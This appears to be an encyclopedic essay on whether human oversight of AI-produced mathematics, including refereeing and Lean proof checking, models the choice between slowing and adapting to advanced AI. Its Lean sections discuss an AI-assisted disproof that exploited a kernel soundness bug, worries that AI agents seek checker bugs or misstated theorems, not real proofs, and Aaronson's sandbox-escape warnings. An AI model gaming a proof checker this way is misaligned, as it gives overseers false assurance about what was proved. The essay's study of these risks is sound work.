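# Human oversight of AI mathematics as a small-scale model of the choice between slowing advanced AI and adapting to it

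## Checking a proof and overseeing an AI system

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to find out what an AI system has done, judge whether it is acceptable, and stop or correct the system in time. In 2026, AI systems strained that ability in mathematics when they began to produce proofs of major theorems faster than mathematicians could read them. Mathematicians can try to slow this work, change how they do their own, or use results that nobody has fully checked. Governments, companies and the public face a seemingly similar choice about AI systems more capable than people, and some observers treat the mathematical case as a small version of it.

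### How mathematicians check a proof

A proof is an argument that a statement follows from stated assumptions, called axioms, and earlier theorems. In the textbook picture, each line follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic, so any patient reader can confirm the proof by working through it. Nathanson (2008), in *Desperately Seeking Mathematical Truth*, called this belief naive. He wrote that many great theorems have only sketches of proofs, which a few experts understand, and that other mathematicians take those experts' word. He also thought that most papers in most refereed journals are not really refereed.

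Journal editors confirm a good part of Nathanson's polemic. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, by the social scientist Christian Greiffenhagen (2023), draws on 95 interviews, nearly all with editors, and a large collection of referee reports. He found that authors leave out steps on purpose because a proof with every detail would be too long to follow. Journals usually ask one specialist referee to check a paper before publication. Reading a paper takes so much work that many editors regard a second report as a waste. Interviewees put the average at eight to ten hours, though one did not think 50 hours unusual and another remembered doing nothing else for six weeks. A mathematics paper is typically published in a journal more than a year after it first appears online.

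Referees usually spend those hours looking for the place where the difficulty has to be, rather than checking line by line. One interviewee, who had worked on the problem and knew where earlier attempts got stuck, opened a 70-page paper at page 37. Referees give less attention to steps that look plausible and to papers by authors with a good record. They seldom find fatal mistakes, and far more often find a gap, a step they cannot follow. At first, nobody may know whether the gap needs one more sentence of explanation or hides an error.

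Seminars and lectures spread the main ideas of a proof, but they are a weak check on its details. When Andrew Wiles lectured on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his colleague Nick Katz attended the course and noticed nothing wrong. Katz later refereed the paper and sent Wiles many questions, one of which exposed a fundamental flaw that Wiles then repaired.

Mathematicians keep checking proofs after publication, mostly as a by-product of other work. Errors tend to surface when somebody applies a theorem or tries to prove it another way, and the author is often the one who finds them. A heavily used theorem therefore gets tested repeatedly, while an error in one that nobody uses may never be found. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, allows time for this checking by waiting at least two years after publication and requiring general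 acceptance among mathematicians. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem about whole numbers, has not gained such acceptance, although he put it online in 2012 and published it in 2021. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix have argued that it is not a proof, and Greiffenhagen found the profession still divided.

Most mathematicians use theorems whose proofs they have never read. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) call this knowledge by testimony. It works tolerably well, judging by Greiffenhagen's interviewees, most of whom believed that serious mistakes in the literature are rare. But it depends on the time of a small number of specialists, and the editors he interviewed were complaining of too many papers and too few referees before AI systems had added any papers.

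A proof assistant is a program that does part of the checking. The author, human or AI, writes the theorem and its proof as code in a language such as Lean, and a small core of the program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. The theorem as written in code is called the formal statement. As Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Solvers to Research*, acceptance establishes only that this exact formal statement follows from the declared axioms and definitions. Humans must still judge whether the statement expresses the theorem its author had in mind, and whether the result is new or important.

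### What overseeing an AI system requires

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which designated people monitor what a system does and produces, and intervene when it creates a risk. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm rarer or milder. An overseer needs enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to change it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) adds two conditions: the self-control to carry the action out and the intention to reduce the risk. *Article 14*, the oversight clause of the EU's AI Act, published online by the European Commission, sets legal requirements for high-risk systems. Overseers must be able to follow the system's operation, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt. They must also stay aware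 of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) distinguishes between watching an AI system in real time, reviewing its logs at intervals, and fixing in advance what it may do. Refereeing resembles periodic review, because the proof is complete before the referee reads it. But a proof changes nothing outside mathematics while it is waiting to be checked, whereas an AI system that steers a car or moves money has already acted by the time a reviewer reads the log.

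The mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of control in machines and animals, worried that people may understand what they build too late for the understanding to be useful, even if they eventually understand all of it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he gave the example of a bottle factory that runs a program for maximum output. The owner could go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have switched the factory off at any time in those six months, but he didn't know that he should.

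Recent writing on AI agents, which plan, act and adjust in repeated steps with little supervision, describes the same difficulty. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that oversight can become overloaded faster than people can step in. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats real-time monitoring as impossible once a system acts faster than people can react, and suggests reducing its speed or scope until supervisors can cope.

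Adding a human reviewer does not solve the problem if the reviewer has no time to think. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of AI-assisted military targeting in which officers approved the system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds, without examining how it had classified the target. Reliable systems also weaken oversight, because people who watch a machine that is nearly always right stop paying attention. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which overseers are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so.

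A gap in ability is harder to close than a gap in speed. More time or staff can help an overseer who is merely slow, but one who is less able than the system may read every step and still miss the flaw, or fail to see what the steps are for. Wiener gave the example of a clever Greek slave with a less intelligent Roman master, and supposed that the slave must often have dominated the master's actions instead of obeying his wishes. Oversight is somewhat easier in mathematics, because following a proof is often easier than finding one and a proof assistant can check the logical steps. But the philosopher Imre Lakatos, whom Greiffenhagen quotes, held that spotting a mistake in an ordinary proof can take as much insight and luck as discovering a proof.

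### Four questions about a result

Asking whether an AI system's work is "right" runs together several questions that can have different answers.

A theorem is correct if its conclusion follows from its assumptions. The nearest equivalent for other AI work is that the output meets its specification, for example that a program passes its tests or a calculation contains no mistakes. A proof assistant can check whether a formally stated theorem is correct without anyone reading the proof.

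A formal statement can be provable without being the theorem its reader thinks it is. Jiang and colleagues note that when an AI translates a theorem into code, the result may compile and have a valid proof even if the translation changed the theorem's meaning, so a person has to compare the code with the original. Wiener described the general problem. If a machine is too fast to interrupt, he wrote, people had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". AI researchers now use the word alignment for making a system pursue what the people responsible for it intend.

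Checking that a proof is correct is different from understanding it, which means grasping why the result holds well enough to explain, use and extend it. The Jacobian conjecture held, roughly, that a polynomial map with an inverse near every point has an inverse overall. In July 2026 an AI model found a counterexample. Max Weinreich (2026), in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, observes that anyone with the training can verify it by hand, but that seeing where it came from is much harder. Sometimes understanding comes after a proof has been checked. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) recounts that early in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle system produced a Lean proof that settled one of Paul Erdős's many problems. A mathematician named Sothanaphan then turned the code into a readable argument. Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age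 of AI*, thinks mathematicians may soon face a major theorem whose proof has passed every check but which nobody can explain.

Checking is useful only if people can act on the result in time. A false theorem does little damage until somebody builds on it. One editor told Greiffenhagen about a doctoral student whose own computations were sound, but whose result failed near the end of the degree because it relied on a mistake in somebody else's published paper. The student lost months or years of work, but mathematicians can usually withdraw a theorem and start again. When an AI system acts directly on the world, people may have only seconds to respond, and some actions can't be corrected.

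A good answer to one of these questions is poor evidence about the others. An overseer can have a correct result that doesn't address the intended problem, or understand exactly what went wrong when it is too late to stop it.

### The events of 2025 and 2026, and three responses

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, up from silver the year before (*Calabi-Yau at 50*, 2026). Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* then describes Ernest Ryu's work with ChatGPT in October on a 1983 problem of Yurii Nesterov's, a November paper on Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, and the First Proof challenge in February 2026. Results on famous problems followed that summer. Howlett's *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture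 days before Tao addressed the International Congress of Mathematicians on 24 July. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the million-dollar Navier–Stokes problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026).

Proofs that arrive at this rate create a backlog of results that no competent person has yet checked or explained. Tao points to the public database of Erdős problems, which already holds dozens of AI-generated submissions. A substantial number of them have no expert vouching for them, and in several cases the submitters have said they are not qualified to judge. He expects a queue at every later stage too, from verification through readable write-ups and refereeing to textbooks.

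Mathematicians and people in other fields can respond to faster AI work in three ways. One is slowing, which means limiting how fast companies and researchers produce or release AI systems, or the systems' results, so that people can keep up. Slowing ranges from a supervisor throttling one machine to total opposition to the use of AI in mathematics, which Weinreich argues for.

Adapting means changing methods, tools, rewards and training so that people can oversee faster work. In mathematics, this includes wider use of proof assistants and Tao's proposal to give less credit for being first to prove a result and more for explaining and refereeing. Outside mathematics, the main technical form of adapting is scalable oversight, in which other AI systems help people judge work they could not judge unaided. Adapting can be combined with slowing, as Tao also wants tight restrictions on AI in the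 training of young mathematicians.

Relying without full checking means using a result when no person or sound checking program has verified everything that the use depends on. Mathematicians did this long before AI. Plus magazine describes a well-known monograph by James Arthur that relied on four of his own unpublished papers. Specialists knew about the possible gaps and thought they were probably harmless, but the warning tended to be forgotten as others built on such work. Reliance begins when somebody cites a proof or builds software on it, so unread proofs stored on a server are only a backlog. Even a theorem that a kernel has accepted can fall into this category, because the user may be depending on a reading of the formal statement that nobody has confirmed.

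## The claim that mathematics is a small-scale model

People who compare AI mathematics with the oversight of advanced AI usually do it in a sentence or two. Written out as an argument, the comparison runs like this:

1. In mathematics, AI systems produce results faster than people can check them.
2. Mathematicians can respond by slowing the work, by adapting to it, or by relying on results without full checking.
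3. People who oversee advanced AI face the same shortage of checking and the same three responses, for the same reasons.
4. Therefore, what happens in mathematics is evidence about what will happen with advanced AI.

The argument depends most on the words "for the same reasons". Hospitals and airports both have queues, but a hospital manager can learn nothing from a shorter queue at the airport unless the two queues have a common cause.

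### What mathematicians say about the backlog and the responses

Many mathematicians agree that checking has fallen behind. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Mohammed Abouzaid, a member of the First Proof team, remarked on how hard it had been to check the AI answers from the challenge's first round. The models made mistakes that no human who knew the vocabulary would make. Such mistakes are a problem for referees, who save time by skipping steps that look plausible. For the second round, the team planned to hire anonymous reviewers, using grant money and donations from AI companies.

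In June 2026, sixteen mathematicians and scholars of mathematics published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. It warned that AI puts increasing pressure on the review system by producing plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs. Scientific American reported that journal editors were receiving more AI proofs than they could vet. Then on 6 October, OpenAI released over 700 papers at once. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, found tremendous ideas in some of them, but called the papers "atrociously written" and noted that some were wrong.

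Formal proofs complicate the first premise because a machine can check them. Alper and colleagues point out that this attracts AI developers to mathematics, since they can generate and check vast numbers of problems and use the results to train their models. Machine checking therefore makes mathematical output easy to confirm and also helps make it plentiful. Anyone who claims that checking has fallen behind has to say whether they mean confirming that proofs are correct or understanding them.

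Mathematicians disagree more about how to respond. Calegari advises adapting, because mathematicians have far more control over how they hire, publish and train students than over "trillion-dollar companies". Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, also takes the technology as given, and asks how mathematicians will adapt and what they must protect before it is irreversibly destroyed. The Leiden signatories leave some room for slowing. They suggest that preserving the discipline's values may be worth getting results later, and they want governments to regulate the industry.

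### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, issued a joint declaration. Terence Tao, who signed it, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, has dissented.

The 25 begin with the purpose famous problems served. Solving one required new ideas, so a solution was a reliable sign that somebody understood more than before. Other mathematicians then worked on those ideas for years, simplifying them and giving talks about them, until a student could learn them from a textbook. The solution was a proxy, an easily observed stand-in for the understanding mathematicians really wanted.

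A company with a strong enough AI system can now get the solution without anyone gaining the understanding. It can also rush to announce the solution before anyone has written it up properly, isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, argues that proofs are a less useful proxy for understanding when they come without it. The medallists go further, warning that mass-producing "true/false" statements could destroy the conditions that new ideas need to develop, since an idea becomes part of mathematics only if willing people develop it and teach it to others.

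How persuasive this is depends on what a reader thinks mathematical progress is. In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2026) describes a "checklist model", in which mathematics advances when somebody solves problems on an agreed list of major problems. Someone who accepts this model has little reason to complain about September 2026. The medallists' complaint makes sense under something closer to her alternative, in which progress is open-ended and depends partly on human purposes and experience.

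The medallists' declaration also says that the mathematical community "functions, in many ways, as a miniature version of humanity", meaning that its members have very different approaches but share core values. This is the phrase that most directly suggests a small-scale model, but it describes the community and doesn't address whether anyone can oversee AI. The medallists come closer to the full comparison when they call their troubles part of "broader alignment issues" that affect other scientific and creative professions and the whole of society. Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, reads them as presenting mathematics as a test case. He finds the same view in the Association for Human Mathematics, which a group of mathematicians launched that week.

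The medallists treat mathematics as a test case for the problem of remembering what a piece of work was meant to achieve once AI has changed how people do it. They expect all of humanity to face this problem, but they don't discuss whether people will still be able to stop or correct an AI system.

The medallists also use "misalignment" differently from most AI researchers, who use it to describe a problem with what an AI system pursues. The medallists' complaint is mainly that AI companies want solved problems as benchmarks, which conflicts with mathematicians' goal of understanding. This complaint would still apply even if OpenAI's model had done exactly what OpenAI asked.

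At one point the medallists do use the word for a gap between the outcome of using AI and its original purpose. This is close to Norbert Wiener's fear of machines that carry out an imitation of what people want, but the medallists' argument still doesn't require a machine with goals of its own. They expect the outcome to depend largely on "the decisions of the humans in control of this new technology", whereas people who worry about advanced AI often doubt that humans will stay in control of it.

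### Solved problems as a warning sign

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson drew a different lesson from the same week's news. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalls that twenty years earlier he and other sceptics found it wildly implausible that an AI would take over the world without warning. They said the warnings would begin with AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites. AI systems would then solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Clay Millennium Problems, and that would be the time to panic.

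Aaronson thinks both things have now happened, and that anyone who accepted the test in 2006 should accept the result. He has no patience with people who respond by naming something else AI has not yet done. He asks whether the news from those few weeks would have looked to him, twenty years earlier, like the beginning of a takeoff in machine intelligence, and answers "yes, absolutely".

Aaronson uses mathematics as a gauge of how capable AI has become and how soon. A gauge has to move with what it measures but need not otherwise resemble it, so his argument would be just as good if mathematicians had no referees and no backlog. He mentions that OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes solution cost at least about $15 million in computing and that probably no human had yet read and understood it. But his conclusion does not indicate whether people who cannot keep up will slow the work, adapt to it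 or rely on it unchecked.

Choosing a warning sign in advance makes it harder to explain away afterwards, but the sign may still be a bad one. The sceptics of 2006 may have assumed that a machine able to solve a Millennium Problem would be able to do nearly everything else too. Alper and colleagues object to this kind of inference. They think it is misleading to use specific mathematical tasks to measure a commercial product's general reasoning, and they treat the idea that skill at proving theorems carries over to other reasoning as an assumption. They were writing before the summer's results, though, and Aaronson's list never depended on mathematics alone. It also includes an agent escaping from its sandbox, which is a warning about AI agents regardless of what mathematical skill shows about general reasoning.

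### From theorems to a power plant

The computer scientist Amit Sahai comes closest to making the whole comparison. *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (Sahai 2026) starts with students he knew as an undergraduate who could understand new mathematics, but only slowly. Most of them gave up on research because others were so much faster. Sahai expects every mathematician to learn soon how that feels. He thinks that if mathematicians respond as those students did and stop trying to understand, they will have abdicated a responsibility to humanity.

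To explain why anyone else should care, he imagines that an AI system designs a one-terawatt nuclear fusion plant based on principles no human had conceived of. The plant promises cheap, clean electricity, and robots are ready to build it. Before approving it, people would need to know how to contain a failure, what happens to the stored energy when the plant shuts down, and whether the materials will behave as expected. They could not rely on decades of experience with similar plants, because no similar plants exist.

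Sahai would leave to AI systems any work they do more reliably than humans, including proving mathematical guarantees. But he argues that a theorem holds only within a model, and somebody still has to understand the model, the experimental evidence for it and how far it might be wrong. He calls leaving those questions and the final decision to AI systems as well "a serious position", but it means accepting enormous decisions whose reasons no human community understands. He would prefer to train a "deployable intellectual reserve" of mathematically sophisticated people society could call on to study such designs. To the objection that AI tools will let a few experts do the work of many, he replies that deep understanding takes each person time, however good the tools are.

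Sahai's example applies the checking problem to a case where mistakes could kill people. It keeps one convenient feature of mathematics, since people can wait to use the design until reviewers have checked it, as they can with a proof. The example does not cover AI systems that are already acting.

Sahai also expects mathematicians to be some of the people who will have to oversee AI, which would make mathematics part of the larger problem as well as a model of it. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, similarly gives mathematical understanding a role in "advancing and aligning" the real-world uses of mathematics. If they are right, a collapse of human expertise in mathematics would contribute to weaker oversight elsewhere, as well as being evidence that oversight there might weaken.

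### An illustration, a forecast and an argument from the easier case

Calling mathematics a small-scale model can be a modest claim or a very strong one. In the modest sense, the comparison is only an illustration that makes a remote-sounding choice easier to picture, and it predicts nothing. An illustration can still mislead people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists who thought of atoms as something like tuning forks. They searched the light from atoms for the patterns such vibrations would produce, but quantum mechanics later explained that light in an entirely different way.

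A stronger claim is the forecast that other fields will later go through what mathematics is going through now. Borretti (2026) gives an especially bleak version in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*. He calls his arguments "somewhat portable" and invites readers to replace mathematics with botany. He expects AI systems to do frontier mathematics, other AI systems to turn it into science, and others to turn the science into engineering, with no human needing to understand any of it. He also expects firms that keep people involved to understand the results to lose to firms that don't. In the terms of the argument above, he predicts that competition will lead people to rely on AI results without fully checking them.

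In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (2026), Po-Shen Loh also thinks that similar logic applies to every industry, but concludes that there will be too few people for all the work. In Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026), a columnist who writes as Post-Postdoc doubts that the mathematical experience will transfer evenly to other fields. The columnist argues that physics is at some level AI-proof because experiments have to decide between theories, and that this is truer the less a field relies on deduction. If so, mathematics is an early case partly because it relies unusually heavily on deduction.

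Some accounts that sound like forecasts are warnings. At a summit OpenAI hosted in August, Daniel Litt described a future in which humans are "mathematically disempowered". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) summarises his worst case as one in which AI produces so much advanced research that nobody has much incentive to keep human experts around. In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), Litt adds that mathematical progress stalls in this scenario even though AI is far better at mathematics than people are. He says that he is not predicting this outcome and that he expects mathematicians to find a way to adapt.

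The argument from the easier case, unlike a forecast, starts from a field where oversight is easier. Mathematicians have kernels to check formal proofs and time to study them, and their mistakes rarely kill anyone. If people lose oversight even in mathematics, they will surely lose it where no machine can confirm the answer and the system acts before anyone has reviewed it.

If mathematicians can't oversee AI mathematics, human oversight will fail in harder cases too, but their success would leave those cases open. Similarly, someone who can't swim one length of a pool won't swim the English Channel, but many people who can swim a length would also fail in the Channel.

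The argument also requires mathematics to be the easier case in every respect that matters, including how much effort people make. Mathematicians are a small profession and, as Alper and colleagues complain, have no recognised role in the corporate decisions that increasingly shape their field. Few people outside the profession suffer if a proof goes unread. A government might spend far more money and accept far more delay to understand a fusion plant than anyone would to understand a theorem. If mathematicians fell behind because hardly anyone with money or power cared, their failure would be weak evidence about cases where many such people do.

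### How to test an analogy

Counting similarities doesn't show whether an analogy is good, because some have nothing to do with the conclusion and some count against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has found an acceptable general rule for inferring one similarity from others. Philosophers have had more success in saying what a good analogy needs.

In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out analogies as two-column tables, with a familiar case in one column and the case people want to learn about in the other. Some rows hold known similarities, some hold known differences, and the rest hold undecided features, which the familiar case has and the other may or may not have. An argument by analogy concludes that the second case probably has one of these undecided features too.

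Hesse saw that similarities between two cases are not enough to support an argument by analogy. In the first case, the shared features must also be causally connected to the further feature being inferred in the second. She rejected an analogy if the two cases were known to differ in something essential to that connection.

Paul Bartha loosened these conditions in 2010. In his account, the connection, which he calls the prior association, can be a mathematical proof or some other clear relationship as well as a cause. He also requires some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the second case, and calls this the potential for generalisation. A difference between the cases is critical if it would break the connection, and other differences don't matter, however striking they are.

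The philosopher Thomas Reid's argument of 1785 for life on other planets makes a simple example, here applied to Mars:

| | Earth | Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | Orbits the sun, has a moon, turns on its axis | Orbits the sun, has moons, turns on its axis |
| Known difference | Mild temperatures over much of the surface | Mostly freezing temperatures |
| Undecided feature | Supports life | May support life |

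Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to conclude that other planets have living creatures. The similarities he lists between those planets and Earth are real, but he gives no reason to think that having a moon or turning on an axis produces life. The cold is a critical difference because it makes life harder to sustain. Adding more similarities may not help either. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so one might argue that Mars has life too. But Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago and probably a better home for life, so in this case being more like Antarctica makes life less likely.

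Reid's argument perhaps shows that life on Mars is worth investigating, and many analogies are meant to show only that much. Showing that something is probably true requires a stronger connection between the things compared. Likewise, the comparison between mathematics and advanced AI can justify studying mathematicians' experience without justifying a forecast about advanced AI based on it.

For both mathematics and advanced AI, it is undecided which response people will settle on and whether they will keep their oversight when they do. The comparison in the table depends on why a backlog leads mathematicians to one response rather than another, and authors give different reasons. Sahai stresses that human understanding takes time. If that is the cause, the most important differences are those that change how much people must understand for themselves, such as having a kernel that can confirm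 the steps. Borretti attributes the response to competition between firms. In that case a kernel would hardly matter, but a law that made every firm wait for its reviewers might break the connection between the backlog and the response. The medallists blame the habit of rewarding solutions instead of understanding. Their reason is the hardest to apply to a power plant, because the people who buy its electricity never wanted to understand it and only need somebody to have made sure that it is safe.

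## What a proof assistant can settle

If AI produces mathematics faster than people can understand it, a lot depends on how much of the checking a machine can do. Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof, which human referees seldom attempt. People then have less to check, though this may still take anywhere from a few minutes to the time needed to read thousands of lines of definitions.

### How Lean turns a proof into code

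The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released Lean in 2013, according to Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026). Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker. Every expression in Lean has a type, which records what kind of thing it is. The number 3, for example, has the type ℕ, the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Many programming languages use types to catch mistakes such as adding a number to a word.

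Lean uses them for proofs too. A mathematical statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. A proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that some number has a certain property is a pair, consisting of a number and a proof that this number has the property. To check a proof, a program has to work out the type of an expression and compare it with the statement. It goes like this:

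1. The author, human or AI, writes the definitions and the formal statement.
2. The author writes the proof, usually as a series of commands called tactics, such as "argue by induction on n" or "simplify both sides".
3. Lean runs the tactics, which build a single expression called the proof term, with every step filled in.
4. The kernel works out the type of the proof term by the rules of Lean's logic and compares it with the formal statement.
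5. If the two match, Lean stores the theorem and later proofs can use it. Otherwise Lean reports an error.

Only the fourth step has to be reliable. The lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. If a badly written tactic or an AI system produces a nonsensical proof term, the term has the wrong type and the kernel rejects it.

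This is why a proof's length doesn't affect how much people can trust the kernel's result. The kernel checks the theorems one at a time, using the same rules for each. Longer proofs do take more computing time. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, quoted the builders of a Lean library that confirms the Riemann hypothesis up to a height of 100 million. The library has 240 million lines, and a supercomputer spent over 240,000 processor hours building it.

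The kernel checks a proof term against a statement and receives no information about the author, so a good reputation can't get an invalid proof accepted.

The people who run the check should still care where the code came from. Lean code can carry out other instructions while it is being compiled, and might in principle delete files or tamper with the checking. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to trick the user or exploit bugs. It treats all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends the strictest available check for them.

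### A provable statement with the wrong meaning

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem stuck : ∃ n : ℕ, n - 1 = n := ⟨0, rfl⟩
```

The formal statement comes before the `:=` sign. It means "there is a natural number n such that n − 1 = n", and `stuck` is only its name. The proof comes after the sign and is a pair, like any proof that some number has a property. The first half is the number 0. The second half, `rfl`, is short for "reflexivity" and stands for the claim that both sides of the equation evaluate to the same value.

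The kernel substitutes 0 for n and checks whether 0 − 1 equals 0. The natural numbers don't include −1, but every function in Lean has to return a value of its declared type, so Lean's designers made subtraction on the natural numbers stop at zero. By that definition 0 − 1 is 0, and the kernel accepts the proof.

The kernel is correct to accept the theorem, which follows from the definition. But the theorem is false in ordinary arithmetic, where subtracting n from both sides would give −1 = 0.

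A reader can catch this from the formal statement alone. It subtracts natural numbers, and anyone who knows that this can go wrong will ask what happens at 0. They can look up the definition of subtraction or have Lean calculate 0 − 1. They can also rewrite the claim in a form that ought to mean the same thing. If they replace ℕ with ℤ, the integers, which include negative numbers, subtraction no longer stops at zero, and Lean will accept a proof that no such n exists. These checks take the same work however long the original proof is.

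A misstatement can also make a theorem harder to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, gives a misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the claim fails when a, b and c are all 0. Nobody can prove this version, and somebody who keeps trying will probably find the mistake.

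The subtraction mistake is more dangerous because it makes a false claim easy to prove, with no error or warning. An AI system that searches for any proof the kernel will accept may well find this kind of shortcut before a real proof.

### What people still have to trust

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. Three days after Kumar published it, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement would follow. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan reported the bug.

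Mathematicians guard against such bugs by running a proof through several kernels written by different people. One of these, Chris Bailey's nanoda, also accepted the false disproof, but only in a week-old version with an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. De Moura concludes that independent kernels still work as a safeguard, since the false disproof needed a different bug in each program, but that users must keep them all up to date.

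Such bugs were rare for years. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that this changed when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people began to worry that an AI agent asked for a proof might look for a bug instead because that was less work. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless somebody told it to.

He responded by building con-leche, a kernel that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the kernel and its proof under Breitner's heavy supervision, and that Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The guarantee assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, contains no contradiction. It doesn't cover the compiler, which turns con-leche's code into a form a computer can run. Breitner therefore used AI to make a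 second version, con-ron, in the programming language Rust, which has a different compiler. A compiler bug could let a false theorem past both kernels only if both compilers had it.

The axioms matter as much as the kernel, because a Lean author can add new ones. An author could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones. Roughly, the first makes two statements equal if they imply each other, the second lets one pick an element from any collection known to be non-empty, and the third makes related objects equal once a mathematician groups them together. Any other axiom on the list should be checked. The list also reveals proofs left unfinished with Lean's placeholder `sorry`.

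People also have to trust the definitions. Most theorems of any depth use terms defined by other terms, and a mistake several layers down changes what the theorem means. Definitions in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, are easier to trust because human experts have reviewed them. But Mathlib doesn't yet cover everything. In November 2026 the Xena post pointed to a formalization of the Hodge conjecture, another of the million-dollar problems, whose statement alone needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib.

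The same post describes a finished proof whose definitions are the weak point. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of all finite groups. An AI system generated the relevant definitions, which take up about 5,600 lines. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked carefully that the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional groups on the list, were right. The author thought that by far the best evidence for these definitions was that Axiom's code proved the theorem.

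That makes some sense. If a slip in a definition had removed one of the groups from the list, the classification would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But if a slip had made the list too broad, the classification might still have been provable, just as Lean's subtraction makes a false equation provable.

Even when every definition is sound, someone has to compare the formal statement with the intended theorem. Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, considers this one of the hardest parts of mathematics. It is easy for a line about subtraction, but for the Hodge conjecture, only a specialist in that field who also reads Lean could do it with any confidence.

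### What "checked in Lean" guarantees

The Xena post offers four tests for anyone who reads that a proof "is checked in Lean":

1. The formal statement matches the theorem as people state it.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that formal statement and not some other one.
4. The resulting proof is valid.

Some of the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 fail the first test. Just under half of the manuscripts came with Lean code. By the post's count, the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems that have it doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The accompanying code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which the post calls impressive but which isn't the conjecture. OpenAI had only supplied some code with each of these papers and never claimed that this code proved the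 conjecture, but a reader who saw the word "Lean" beside the title could easily assume it did.

Compiling a formal proof can require a more powerful computer than the person checking it has. When Anthropic wrote 13 million lines of Lean to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the post's author to look at the code, but the author's computer ran out of memory. The author refused to vouch for anything until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

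The phrase also doesn't mean that the accompanying paper's argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that, by the usual standard, an AI system succeeds in translating a written proof into Lean if Lean accepts any proof of the theorem. The system is free to change the argument, and may replace a faulty step with a sound one. They find that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to its written proof. They also argue that no general procedure can guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical prose, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve.

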